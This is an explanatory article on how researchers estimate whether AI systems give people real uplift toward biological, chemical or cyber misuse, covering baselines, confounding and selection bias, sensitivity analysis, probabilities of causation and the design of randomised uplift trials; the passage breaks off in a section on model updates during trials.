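# Does AI Enable Misuse or Only Accompany It? Causal Evidence on Dual-Use Capabilities

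## What uplift means and why co-occurrence is not enough

AI uplift is the difference between what a person or group can do with an AI system and what they could do without it. AI companies, governments and security researchers use the idea to assess whether chatbots and similar systems help people make weapons or attack computer networks. Incidents alone rarely answer that question, because people now use AI for all sorts of work. An investigator who learns that someone used a chatbot in a suspicious project has found co-occurrence, which means that AI use and the activity appeared together. The chatbot may have enabled the project or only accompanied it.

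### One grant application, four questions

Take an invented case. A virologist at a military research institute asks a chatbot to help her draft a grant application. Her project concerns the mutations that let a virus escape the immune system. A safety filter, which is software that scans conversations for dangerous content, flags the draft, and an analyst at the AI company opens the file. The analyst faces four questions that people easily run together:

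1. Was the activity harmful?
2. Did the user intend harm?
3. Did the AI contribute to the work?
4. Would the work have gone ahead without the AI?

The grant's topic does not settle whether the activity was harmful. Knowledge of immune escape helps vaccine designers, but it would also help someone who wanted a more dangerous virus. Such knowledge is dual use, meaning that it has both beneficial and harmful applications. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* notes that the AI capabilities that help scientists understand disease and develop therapies also have implications for biological security. Computer security is dual use too, since defenders must find a software flaw to repair it and intruders must find it to exploit it.

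Intent is even harder to establish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a similar real case, involving a grant application on the chikungunya virus. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not assert that the scientists in its biological cases intended harm. The report also mentions Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science. The virologist could therefore answer truthfully about her own aims and still be wrong about the purpose of the programme that pays her.

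The analyst can partly tell from the conversation whether the AI contributed. The chatbot may have proposed the central hypothesis, or it may have corrected some English. But the conversation doesn't show whether the work would have gone ahead anyway. That depends on the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the AI system had been unavailable and everything else had been the same. Perhaps the virologist has written a dozen such applications unaided and would have finished this one two weeks later. Saving two weeks would still be a gain in speed, and Anthropic's investigators look for uplift in the speed, scale and depth of an operation. Nobody can observe the same virologist both with and without the chatbot, so researchers estimate counterfactuals from comparison groups.

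Her institute's name is relevant to harm and intent but has almost no bearing on what the chatbot added. The fact that she used a chatbot is just as uninformative if most virologists now draft their applications this way, because harmless and alarming proposals will then come with similar chat logs. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies the point to workplaces, where AI use and better performance can appear together because the keenest staff took up AI first, or because managers reorganised at the same time. Common causes like these can look like an effect of AI, and so can the filter's selection of which conversations an analyst reads.

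### Compared with what, for whom, at what and when

The word "uplift" suggests that AI access improves performance. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running uplift studies, and call the term a misnomer because some studies find no gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* prefers "treatment effect", which does not imply a gain or a loss, and criticises AI organisations for giving "uplift" conflicting meanings. Some apply it to any gain in human performance, and others only to help for people who mean harm.

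A bigger source of confusion is the baseline, the alternative with which someone compares AI access. There is always some alternative. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so a study of the assistants measures a gain over autocomplete or over whatever else the comparison group had to hand. The large AI companies have made different choices here. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, measures additional harm from misuse against a baseline without generative AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes as its baseline for biological and chemical weapons unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps that date. In a study at Amazon, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues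 (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, gave their comparison group a traditional search engine. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

A model's measured uplift can depend heavily on the baseline. Suppose that novices complete a laboratory design task 10% of the time with tools from 2021, 25% of the time with a free model released last year, and 27% of the time with a new model. It would be correct to report the new model's uplift as 17 percentage points over the 2021 tools or as 2 points over the free model.

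The smaller figure is closer to what people mean by marginal risk, the risk that a system adds beyond what existing tools make possible. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a framework for assessing it in models whose weights anyone can download. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, an assessor specifies the threat, examines the risk and defences that exist without the open model, presents evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainty. Marginal risk therefore depends on defences as well as uplift, so a model can make attackers more capable while adding little risk if defenders improve quickly enough. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to cyberattacks, bioweapons and other misuse, they judged the existing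 research insufficient to characterise the marginal risk.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a "boiling frog" problem with baselines that move with the market. Each new model may add only slightly to the risk from the one before, so every release looks acceptable while the total risk climbs. OpenAI's fixed-date baseline guards against this, but it also counts help that people can already get elsewhere toward the newest model's risk. Google uses both kinds of comparison. It defines its capability levels against a world without generative AI, and when deciding on a release it also considers whether other public models are similarly capable and less well protected. These comparisons are compatible because one addresses whether a model is dangerous and the other whether releasing it would change anything.

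Uplift also depends on the user. The lower of OpenAI's two biological thresholds covers novices with a basic technical background who want to make known threats, and the higher one also covers experts who want to make new ones. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes. For their biological trial, Gupta and colleagues recruited people who had passed at least one college-level course in a subject like microbiology but had not completed a degree in the field. The invented virologist belongs to none of these novice groups. A chatbot that teaches the trial's participants a great deal might teach her no virology but still save her two weeks of writing.

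The task also matters. Gupta and colleagues measured how much the model helped people write a plan from scratch and, separately, how much it helped them improve an existing plan. In at least one domain, the two effects were statistically significant in opposite directions. Researchers can also study only a few of the routes to a harmful outcome, and one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees warned that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on the others.

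Uplift also depends on when it is measured, because models change, free alternatives improve and users learn. An interviewee at an AI company expected little uplift for someone who had never used generative AI, but thought that person might succeed at the same task after six months of practice. A usable claim about uplift therefore specifies the people, the task, the kind of AI access, the comparison and the period. "AI gives uplift in biology" specifies only the task, and only loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a similar template for such claims.

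### From test score to harm

Reports about dangerous AI often treat four different findings as one:

- **A model's test score.** The model answers questions or completes exercises, usually with no human user involved.
- **A user's improved performance.** People do a task better with the model than comparable people do without it.
- **A completed harmful act.** Someone carries out an attack in which the AI played a part.
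- **A change in overall harm.** The world suffers more attacks, or worse ones, than it otherwise would have.

Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the next. The Amazon study shows the gap between what a model can produce and what its users gain. Gupta and colleagues had 527 participants with limited training write attack plans for invented scenarios, and experts scored the plans without knowing which ones had involved the model. The experts also judged the model's instruction to be as good as an expert's or better in 19% of the biological samples and 69% of the chemical ones, and the share passed the study's 10% threshold in all four domains. But the researchers found material uplift only in the radiological domain. They defined it as a statistically reliable gain of at least a tenth of the scoring scale over plans made with a search engine, so there may have been smaller gains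 in the other domains that did not count. Amazon added safeguards, and the model was back below the thresholds in follow-up tests before its broad release.

Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are projections. To complete an attack, someone with a good plan would still need materials, equipment, manual skill and nerve, and would have to evade the police.

Companies often have to act on the earliest kind of evidence. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a model, it relied on test results and expert assessments to judge what the model might be able to do, before anyone had measured actual harm.

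A completed attack that used AI may not change overall harm if the attacker would have struck anyway or if it replaced another attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts by estimating the risk from attackers who use little or no AI, then splits AI's effect into three parts: a higher chance that an attack succeeds, more attacks, and the ability to reach richer or better-defended victims. AI could help an attacker launch many more attacks while barely raising the chance that each one succeeds. Similarly, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lists the capability that would help a novice and the expected rise in terror attacks in separate columns, and Google DeepMind considers the help an attacker gets separately from the harm that might follow.

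Anthropic defines "uplift" more loosely, as either the boost in capability or "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". The two may be nearly the same in a computer intrusion with known victims. They differ in the case of a grant application, where the chatbot may have made the virologist faster but nobody has been harmed.

### A trial in miniature

A randomised trial is the most direct way to estimate a counterfactual for a group of people. Suppose researchers give 200 biology students a task and randomly choose 100 who may use an AI model, while the other 100 have only the internet. Because the choice is random, the groups should not differ systematically in talent, motivation or earlier training, only in their access to AI. In the end, 30 of the students with AI complete the task, compared with 20 of those without.

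The risk ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. If 30% succeed with AI and 20% succeed without it, the ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually an illness. The ratio doesn't show the starting rate, so a careful reader checks both rates. A rise from 2% to 3% also gives 1.5.

Chance may also have put a few more able students in one group. A confidence interval expresses that uncertainty as a range of values that fit the data reasonably well. For a risk ratio, the usual approximate 95% interval is

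exp( ln(RR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/b − 1/n₂) )

where RR is the risk ratio, a and b are the numbers of successes with and without AI, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. Here the square root comes to about 0.25, and the interval runs from 0.92 to 2.46. If researchers repeated the whole trial many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true ratio.

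This interval includes both 1, which would mean the AI made no difference, and 2, which would mean it doubled novices' success rate, enough to worry many people. The trial was too small to tell these possibilities apart. Because the interval includes 1, many researchers would report "no statistically significant uplift", which readers often misread as evidence that the AI made no difference. With 1,000 students in each group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 1.28 and 1.75, which excludes 1.

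Even the larger trial gives only an average for students on one task, so the analyst could not use it to determine whether the virologist would have finished her application unaided.

### What each mistake costs

The analyst still has to decide, and could make either of two mistakes. The first is to restrict the virologist because of where she works and what she studies. If her project is vaccine research, the restriction hinders medicine without preventing any misuse. This mistake could be common if companies treat affiliation as proof of misuse. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with state institutions it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential.

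The opposite mistake is to leave her alone because nobody can prove she means harm. Anthropic regards open malice as a sign of an unsophisticated user, since capable actors can present each request as plausible research. A company that waited for proof of intent would mostly catch careless users. The help would also be just as real if she meant no harm but the people directing her programme did.

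OpenAI has treated some models as having crossed a danger threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence that they had. The added safeguards sometimes block legitimate researchers' work. OpenAI and Anthropic have both turned to trusted access as a partial remedy. OpenAI announced a programme for trusted biodefence developers in May 2026, and Anthropic concluded that such programmes are the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities. The companies decide what a scientist may use partly by her institution and record, and they need not first establish that their AI made her dangerous.

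## How shared context can imitate a causal effect

Nobody can see how the virologist would have done without the chatbot. Statisticians represent the missing comparison by giving each person two potential outcomes, Y(with AI) and Y(without AI). The effect of the AI on that person is the difference:

effect = Y(with AI) − Y(without AI)

Suppose Y is 1 if a person reaches a certain capability and 0 if she doesn't. The AI's effect on Y is 1 if she succeeds only with the AI, 0 if the AI makes no difference, and −1 if she succeeds only without it. We can't observe her outcome both with and without the AI, a problem that Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference".

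Holland described two ways round it. One is to assume that the thing under study stays the same from one trial to the next. Someone who flicks a light switch on and off can learn what the switch does, because the room hardly changes in between. The virologist does change, since by her second application she has learned from the first. The other way is to give up on the individual and estimate an average over a population, with some people using AI and others going without. That works if the people without AI show what would have happened to the AI users. Often they don't, and then the gap between the groups has two parts:

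gap between users and non-users = average effect on the users + gap that would have existed anyway

The second part can come from context, meaning the occupation, institution or community in which people use AI. This second part can be large even when the first is zero.

The definition also assumes that "with AI" and "without AI" each mean one thing. Paskov and colleagues point out that frequent model updates make this assumption less plausible, and that AI built into everyday work makes the "without AI" condition hard to define.

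### Common causes, reverse causation and selection

Researchers often draw their causal assumptions as diagrams in which each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) introduces the idea with an invented finding that people without gum disease own more bookshelves. Wealth and education lead to both healthier gums and more bookshelves, so buying a bookshelf would not improve anyone's gums.

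Expertise can play the same part in AI misuse:

AI use ← expertise → dangerous capability

Experts use AI because their jobs involve reading papers and writing code, and they are capable because of their training. They would be more capable than other people even without AI. Expertise is therefore a confounder, a factor that influences both AI use and the outcome.

With reverse causation, the harmful activity leads to the AI use:

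harmful project → AI use

People who have already decided to attack a company look for tools, including chatbots. A plan that predates the first chat cannot have come from the chatbot. Even if the chats came first, a confounder could explain both the chats and the plan. Influence can also run both ways, since someone with a vague plan may consult a chatbot, find the plan more workable and return with further questions. Standard causal diagrams do not allow loops, so a researcher would have to draw the plan in January, the chats in February and the plan in March as separate items, and would need records for each date.

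Selection is less intuitive, because the trouble comes from an effect that two things share:

AI use → investigation ← suspicious context

Epidemiologists call a shared effect of two factors a collider. When AI use and a suspicious workplace both make an investigation more likely, looking only at investigated people can create a link between the two. Selecting on a collider can therefore distort associations as well as estimates of how common something is. Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) observe in *Collider scope* that people often expect selection to distort those estimates but leave associations largely intact.

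Suppose that half of all people use AI, whether they work at a suspect institute or somewhere else, and take 1,000 people from each of the four combinations. Investigators open files on 1% of the people with neither attribute, 4% of those who only use AI and 5% of those who only work at a suspect institute. The pattern in the files then depends on how often they investigate people with both:

| Chance of investigation with both attributes | AI users among investigated staff of suspect institutes | AI users among other investigated people |
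|---|---|---|
| 8% | 62% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 60% | 92% | 80% |

In the population, AI use has nothing to do with the institute. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity*, give the general rule. If the two causes multiply exactly, as in the middle row, the sample contains no false association. If their joint effect is smaller than that, the association is negative, and if it is larger, the association is positive. A filter that searches chat logs for the names of certain institutes would push the files toward the bottom row. (An AI company's own files are more extreme still, since everyone in them used its AI.)

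Griffith and colleagues describe how unstable such results can be. Users of a British symptom-tracking app who took ACE inhibitors, a blood-pressure drug, were twice as likely as other users to report COVID-19, even after adjustment for age, sex, weight and two relevant illnesses. In an earlier, smaller batch of data, the odds ratio was above four. Among people who had taken a COVID-19 test, the drugs looked mildly protective. The simplest explanation, they write, is that selection differed between these groups.

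### An AI that helps nobody

A worked example shows how large an association confounding alone can produce. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 10,000 are specialists. Of the specialists, 80% use AI and one in ten reaches a dangerous capability. Of the other 90,000 people, 20% use AI and one in a thousand reaches the capability. Within each group, AI use does not change these rates.

| | AI users | AI users who reach it | Non-users | Non-users who reach it | Risk ratio |
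|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 8,000 | 800 (10%) | 2,000 | 200 (10%) | 1 |
| Others | 18,000 | 18 (0.1%) | 72,000 | 72 (0.1%) | 1 |
| Everyone | 26,000 | 818 (3.15%) | 74,000 | 272 (0.37%) | 8.6 |

AI users are 8.6 times as likely as non-users to reach the capability, although the AI has helped nobody reach it. The whole ratio comes from the difference in the share of specialists, who make up 31% of the AI users and 2.7% of the non-users. A larger sample, even one of ten million people, would still give a ratio of 8.6 and would make the researcher more confident in it.

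The ratio is useful for prediction, so an investigator looking for dangerously capable people would do well to start with the AI users. But if a government cut off everyone's AI access, the number of capable people would stay at 1,090. Bashir and colleagues make the same distinction between prediction and causation with smokers' yellow fingertips, which may help predict gum disease without causing it.

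A researcher who knows who the specialists are can correct for this by calculating the risk ratio within each group, which is 1 in both. To get a single figure, she can weight each group by its share of the population. The share of people reaching the capability would be 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1%, or 1.09%, whether everyone used AI or nobody did, so the adjusted risk ratio is 1.

Now suppose she has to rely on job titles, which identify a random half of the specialists. The remaining 5,000 are counted among the "others", where the risk ratio is now 8.1, hardly below the crude figure. Even if job titles identify 90% of the specialists, the ratio among the "others" is 4.1. A few hidden specialists can raise the ratio this much because each is a hundred times as likely to succeed as a non-specialist.

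Intent is harder to record than skill. People who mean harm may try harder at the task and also use AI more, and few of them will admit their intent in a survey. Griffith and colleagues also warn that adjusting for a shared consequence can create bias, so a researcher who controlled for past police investigations could reintroduce the selection problem. Randomly assigning AI access avoids these problems, even for traits that nobody has recorded.

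### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

Without an experiment, a researcher can still work out how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce the result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, describe its strength with two numbers. In the example, the first, g, is how many times as common specialists are among AI users as among non-users. The second, h, is how many times as likely specialists are to reach the capability as other people. Ding and VanderWeele proved that confounding can inflate a risk ratio by at most the factor

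B = (g × h) / (g + h − 1)

Here g is 11.4 and h is 100, so B is about 10.3. That is more than 8.6, so expertise alone could account for the whole association.

A researcher who cannot identify the specialists does not know g or h. For this situation VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, proposed the E-value. It is the smallest strength that would be enough to explain away the association if g and h were equal:

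E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

The E-value for the crude ratio in the example is about 16.6. If one of the two numbers is below 16.6, the other has to be above it, as with 11.4 and 100.

An E-value of 16.6 would look impressive in much of medicine. VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study in which formula-fed babies were 3.9 times as likely as breastfed babies to die of respiratory infections. The E-value was 7.2, or 3.0 for the lower end of the confidence interval, and they considered the evidence for causation reasonably strong. The study had not controlled for smoking, but smoking could not have explained the result even if it quadrupled the risk of death and was twice as common among the mothers who used formula.

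Dangerous technical capabilities are different because they depend heavily on training. An h of 100 for expertise is believable in virology, so an E-value of 16.6 offers little reassurance. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, explain that they and their co-authors have set no cut-offs because what counts as a large E-value depends on the exposure, the outcome and the adjustments already made. They suggest comparing the E-value with the strength of confounders that researchers have measured. They also warn that even a large E-value may be weak evidence when several confounders are missing. In studies of AI misuse, the missing confounders could easily include skill, motive, money and institutional support.

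The E-value deals only with confounding. It gives no protection against selected case files or mistakes about who used AI.

### Checks with a known answer

Another way to look for hidden bias is to repeat the analysis on an outcome that the suspected cause cannot have affected. *A Selective Review of Negative Control Methods in Epidemiology* (Shi, Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2020) describes a study of flu vaccination in elderly people. Vaccination appeared to reduce hospital admissions for flu after the flu season (risk ratio 0.82), but it also appeared to reduce admissions for injuries (risk ratio 0.83). Flu vaccines don't prevent injuries, so the researchers took this as a sign of confounding that their adjustments had missed, probably because people who get vaccinated also look after their health in other ways.

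Injuries served as a negative control outcome, one that the exposure cannot cause. Researchers can also use a negative control exposure, which cannot cause the outcome. For example, researchers studying how a mother's smoking affects her unborn child have repeated the analysis with the father's smoking. If his smoking has a similar association with the child's health, the cause may be something about the family rather than her smoking.

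Similar checks are possible for AI. A researcher could find out who already had the capability in 2019, before today's chatbots existed. If the specialists in the worked example had the same skills then, today's AI users would have been 8.6 times as likely as non-users to have the capability in 2019, and AI could not have caused that difference. As a negative control exposure, the researcher could use paid reference-management software, which specialists also favour but which doesn't teach virology. Air-pollution researchers often use future pollution, because next month's smog cannot cause this month's asthma. Future AI use would be a less reliable control, because gaining the capability might lead people to use AI more.

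A study can be biased even if it finds no association with its negative control. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) explains that a negative control for a particular bias must share that bias but be free of the causal effect. Researchers cannot verify from the data that the control shares the bias, and the paper cites a review of 184 papers with negative controls in which only 4.3% explained why it should. The 2019 check, for example, would detect long-standing expertise but miss people who formed their plans in 2025. A bias can also go undetected because the sample is small or because another bias cancels it out. If a study does find an association with the control, the cause may not be unmeasured confounding in the main comparison. *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) notes that selection or measurement error can also produce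 such an association.

### From groups to a single attack

Even a perfect estimate for a group doesn't settle what happened in one case. Courts face this problem when people blame a product for an illness. In 2014, more than 3,000 women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, use the lawsuit to distinguish general causation (whether the drug can cause diabetes) from specific causation (whether it caused a particular woman's diabetes). The court held that the plaintiffs had not established general causation for the lower doses, though it was willing to consider it for the highest dose. It did not find specific causation in either of the two test cases. Uplift trials provide evidence of general causation, but someone investigating one attack needs to establish specific causation.

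*Individual Causation with Biased Data* (2023) describes the usual legal test as whether the outcome would have occurred "but for" the exposure. The answer depends on what the exposure is compared with. Dawid and Musio ask whether the comparison for a woman who took 80 mg of a drug for three years should be no drug, 40 mg, or only two years of treatment. An investigator might likewise ask what would have happened without one model, without any AI, or without only the answers that safeguards should have blocked. The answer also depends on the time frame. If the virologist would have finished her application two weeks later without the chatbot, then the chatbot was a but-for cause of her finishing by the original date but not of her finishing at all.

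The but-for test also gives odd results when help was available from several places. In a standard philosophical example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so her throw is not a but-for cause. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that handles this case by holding fixed what actually happened to the backup, which here means that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. With that held fixed, the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown, so her throw is an "actual cause".

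If a chatbot explains a technique to an attacker who would otherwise have found it in a public manual, the chatbot is an actual cause of the attack, like Suzy's throw, but it provides no uplift over the manual. If the attacker instead uses both and either would have been enough, the attack is overdetermined, and neither source alone is a but-for cause. Under the definition Woydt and colleagues use, the two sources together are the cause, and each is part of it.

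Two AI models can overdetermine an attack in the same way, with either one providing enough help on its own. Each developer could truthfully say that withdrawing its own model would have changed nothing, even though withdrawing both would have prevented the attack. Anyone who measures one model's uplift against a baseline that includes the other will find no uplift.

### How many successes needed the AI?

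When the evidence in a case cannot settle the but-for question, data from similar people may at least give a probability. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define two. The probability of necessity (PN) concerns people who used the AI and succeeded, and is the chance that they would have failed without it. The probability of sufficiency (PS) concerns people who went without the AI and failed, and is the chance that they would have succeeded with it. Under two assumptions,

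PN = 1 − 1/RR

PS = (p₁ − p₀) / (1 − p₀)

where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI.

In the small trial described earlier, 30 of 100 students succeeded with AI and 20 of 100 without, for a risk ratio of 1.5. Leaving chance aside, the groups were alike, so 20 of the 30 would have succeeded anyway and the other 10 needed the AI. PN is 10/30, or one third. PS is 10/80, so one in eight of the students who failed without AI would have succeeded with it.

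The first assumption is that there is no confounding. The 100,000-person example shows what happens otherwise. The formula gives 1 − 1/8.56, which suggests that 88% of the AI users' successes needed the AI, when in fact none did. Tian and Pearl supply a correction, which adds

(success rate of non-users − success rate if nobody used AI) / (share of the population who used AI and succeeded)

A randomised trial could measure what the success rate would be if nobody used AI, which here is 1.09%. The correction is then (0.37% − 1.09%) / 0.82%, or about −88%, which brings the estimate down to zero.

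Confounding can also make PN look too small. In a hypothetical lawsuit from Tian and Pearl, a trial finds 16 deaths per 1,000 patients with a drug and 14 per 1,000 without it, so the formula gives a PN of only 12.5%. Among patients who choose for themselves, 2 per 1,000 who take the drug die, compared with 28 per 1,000 who avoid it. Together, these figures imply that everyone who chose the drug and died would have lived without it, because the terminally ill patients had all avoided it. AI could follow the same pattern if experts worked unaided and only people who would otherwise fail used a chatbot. A trial might then find a small average gain even though nearly all the successes among voluntary users depended on the AI.

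The second assumption is that the AI never turns a success into a failure, but wrong advice can do that. Suppose the AI led 5 of every 100 students to abandon a method that would have worked. Only 15 of the 20 students who could succeed alone would still do so, so the other 15 of the 30 successes, or half, would have needed the AI. If it misled all 20, all 30 successes would have needed it. The trial's results are the same in each case, so without this assumption PN could be anywhere from one third to 1. Even with a risk ratio of 1, the AI could have helped 10 students and misled 10 others.

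Courts have often treated a risk ratio above 2 as the threshold for legal responsibility. If there is no confounding, a ratio above 2 means that PN is more than one half. But Dawid and Musio stress that a ratio below 2 does not mean that PN is less than one half, as the example of the misled students shows. So a trial that found a ratio of 1.5 would not be enough reason to dismiss the AI's role.

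Information about subgroups can narrow the range. Suppose half of the students in each group are beginners, who succeed 40% of the time with AI and 8% without. The experienced students succeed 20% of the time with AI and 32% without, perhaps because they follow bad advice. The totals are still 30 and 20. Only 4 beginners succeeded without AI, so at least 16 of the 20 who succeeded with it must have needed it, and PN for the whole group is at least 16/30, or 53%.

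Dawid and Musio have to assume that a person resembles the people in the data before applying any of these figures to that person. A PN of one third might be a fair estimate for another biology student, but it would be a poor one for the virologist, who has years of training. Tian and Pearl consider PN and PS too crude for events that unfold in several stages. In a long attack, the AI might have been unnecessary for most of the work and still have solved the one problem that would have stopped the attacker.

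## How a randomised uplift trial controls for confounds

In the 100,000-person example, a useless AI looked powerful because expertise was linked to AI use. A randomised trial removes that link by assigning people to its arms (groups) at random, which spreads expertise, motivation, money and intent roughly evenly across them.

But randomisation makes the arms comparable only at the moment of assignment. After that, control participants may secretly use a chatbot, people may drop out, and an AI company may change its model. The 16 researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed in mid-2025 had encountered many such problems. They discussed 16 studies, all but one randomised. Seven aimed at least partly to assess worst-case misuse by an attacker. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Only one interviewee worked at an AI company, so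 the interviews reveal little about how these companies run their own trials.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) gives 33 recommendations that draw on medicine, economics, psychology and software engineering. Nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI trials.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates most of the steps. The trial tested whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, helped 153 novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, the participants used non-pathogenic materials to attempt five tasks that stand in for the stages of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

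### The question and the participants

Researchers first have to define success. Hong and colleagues used the share of participants who completed three core tasks. They also had to decide whose success mattered, and when. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that people don't distinguish between how well users do with AI now and how well they would do a few years after a model's release, when they have become much better at using it. A trial measures how well users do now, but a company deciding whether to release a model often needs to know how well they would do later.

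Researchers who study misuse can't recruit real attackers, so they recruit students or professionals. In the Amazon study, Gupta and colleagues gave each participant a persona with a life history, a path to radicalisation and motives. A persona may help someone plan as an attacker would, but it doesn't give them an attacker's patience or willingness to take risks. Random assignment makes the comparison fair for the people in the trial, but it can't correct for the ways they differ from real attackers.

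Participants also differ in how well they use AI. Random assignment spreads that skill across the arms, but the estimate still depends on how skilled the participants are. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI before assigning them to arms. If they had trained only the AI arm, the trial would have measured the effect of AI and training together. They suggest that, even after this training, participants may have lacked the prompting skill needed to use AI effectively, in which case the trial would underestimate what practised users could do.

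### Random assignment

Some studies of AI use don't assign participants at random. *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026) recruited 90 programmers and put those who had never or rarely used AI for programming into the groups without it. That may be acceptable in an exploratory study of how programmers behave, but it would bias an estimate of uplift, because the groups differed in AI experience, and in anything correlated with it, before the tasks began.

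Chance can also produce uneven groups, especially in small trials. Suppose 20 of 200 participants are already skilled. If researchers randomly assign 100 people to each arm, one arm will get at least 13 of the 20 in about one trial in four. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* therefore recommends that trials with fewer than 500 people measure AI skill and subject expertise beforehand and randomise separately within each level. Randomising the 20 skilled people separately would put ten in each arm. This method balances only the traits that researchers measure, so differences in other traits are still left to chance.

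The people running a trial must also be unable to influence which arm a participant joins. A recruiter who knew that the next place was in the AI arm might save it for someone promising. Hong and colleagues had an independent statistician assign participants using random numbers that the US standards agency publishes at fixed times. They registered in advance which times they would use, so anyone could check that nobody had redrawn the assignments after an unwelcome result.

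Researchers can also compare people with themselves. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten people from non-scientific backgrounds alternate between working with and without AI on successive computer-based ("in silico") tasks. This design controls for differences in talent, but it may not control for learning. Someone who picks up a method from a chatbot on Monday can use it on Tuesday's task without AI, which makes the chatbot look less useful than it was.

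In one of the Amazon study's comparisons, a group wrote attack plans without the model on the first day and revised them with it on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of any improvement may have come from the second day's work. The study's other comparison avoids this problem because it uses first-day plans from different people, some of whom had the model from the start.

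### Keeping AI out of the control arm

The comparison group in most misuse trials is an internet-only arm, which may use ordinary online sources but no AI model. The AI arm gets the same sources plus the AI. Keeping AI out of the internet-only arm has become harder because many search engines now put an AI-written summary at the top of the page. *ChatGPT* (2026), a ten-person study of programmers working on unfamiliar code, banned these summaries in its control group, but one participant opened them twice by mistake. Zhang and colleagues had participants use the search engine's "Web" tab, which leaves the summaries out. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the participants' laptops and on the network. They also let participants read discussion forums but not post, so that nobody could ask an expert for help. Even with these measures, participants can still come across web pages that other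 people have written with AI.

Some control participants also deliberately break the rules by using AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees contrasted this with drug trials, where patients in the control group probably can't get the drug. Participants in an AI trial can easily open a chatbot on their phones. Researchers call any AI use in the control arm contamination. If the AI helps, contamination improves the control arm's results and makes the uplift look smaller. Underestimating uplift is the dangerous error in a safety trial because it may falsely reassure people.

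The interviewees suggested several remedies:

- giving participants restricted laptops and blocking AI sites on the network
- monitoring AI use and removing people who break the rules
- holding an "amnesty" after the study, when participants can admit to using AI without penalty
- keeping the two arms apart, with separate schedules or recruitment in different places

Paying participants for good results imitates a real attacker's motivation, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out secret AI use, but they considered it unlikely because most of the people doing the written tasks were staff who worked on site for hourly pay with no performance bonus.

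Separating the arms also prevents spillover, in which AI-arm participants pass on what they have learned. Hong and colleagues put the arms in separate spaces. But anything that affects one space, such as a faulty instrument, then affects a whole arm and could look like an effect of AI.

The AI and control arms should differ only in access to AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control arm the same interface with the AI features switched off, because a well-designed workspace can help people even without a chatbot.

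### When the model changes

An AI company can update a model in the middle of a trial without telling the researchers. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed was planning a cybersecurity study with a public model that could run code and install software. Then the model began to refuse far more requests, although its name had not changed, and the researchers could no longer use the earlier version.

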